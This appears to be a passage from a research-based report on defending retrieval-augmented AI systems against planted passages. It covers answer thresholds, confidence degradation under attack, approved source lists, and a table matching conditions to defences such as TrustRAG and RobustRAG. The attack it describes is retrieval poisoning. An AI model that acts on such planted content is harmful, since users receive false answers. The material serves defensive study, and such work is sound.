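With the same values as before, answering is better than declining when the probability of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L). This threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and 90% if it loses nine times as much.

The model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of that probability. In a separate test, He asked the model to rate its answers from 1 to 5. Answers rated 5 were correct 91.4% of the time on clean documents, but 61.6% of the time when half of the questions were under attack. An operator can get a better estimate by using the test plan to measure how often the system is right when memory and the passages agree, when they conflict, and when memory provides no answer. If no answer reaches the limit but two have real support, showing both with their sources is usually more useful than refusing to answer.

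Source records help because they include information that a passage's text can't prove, such as its publisher, publication date and document version. The approved list was the most effective defence in the building-regulations study, although it involved no check of content. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and He recommends doing so before the system indexes a document, so that text from unapproved documents can't enter through a graph.

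Nobody can tell how many of the passages retrieved for a live question were planted, so the choice of method has to depend on who can add to the collection, how much the model knows about the subject, and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

| Conditions | Suitable method | When sources disagree | What source records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches with little risk of attack | Recalled passage and removal of irrelevant text, with grouping if tests show a gain | Give the best-supported answer | Dates that expose outdated answers |
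| Planted passages likely, model knows the subject | TrustRAG | Answer if memory and the remaining passages agree, otherwise show both | A limit of one vote per publisher |
| Planted passages likely, model doesn't know the subject | CoordGuard with a tested threshold | Decline unless independent publishers support one answer | Evidence of independence, which memory can't supply |
| Honest passages clearly in the majority, operator wants a guarantee | RobustRAG for short answers, ReliabilityRAG (with a weaker guarantee) for long ones | Decline if no answer has a clear lead | Grounds for believing in the honest majority |
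| Several people or things share a name | Sorting by subject before comparing answers, or MADAM-RAG | List each answer with its subject and source | A check that each subject exists |
| Official rules that change | Approved documents with versions and dates | Give the rule in force and mention any pending change | The main protection |
| Only unverified pages address the question, model knows nothing | None of these methods | Decline, or say who makes the claim | Signs that the pages share a publisher |

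When someone's safety depends on a building rule, such as the width of an escape stair, He recommends that a competent person check the value against the official document, however well the system has done in tests.
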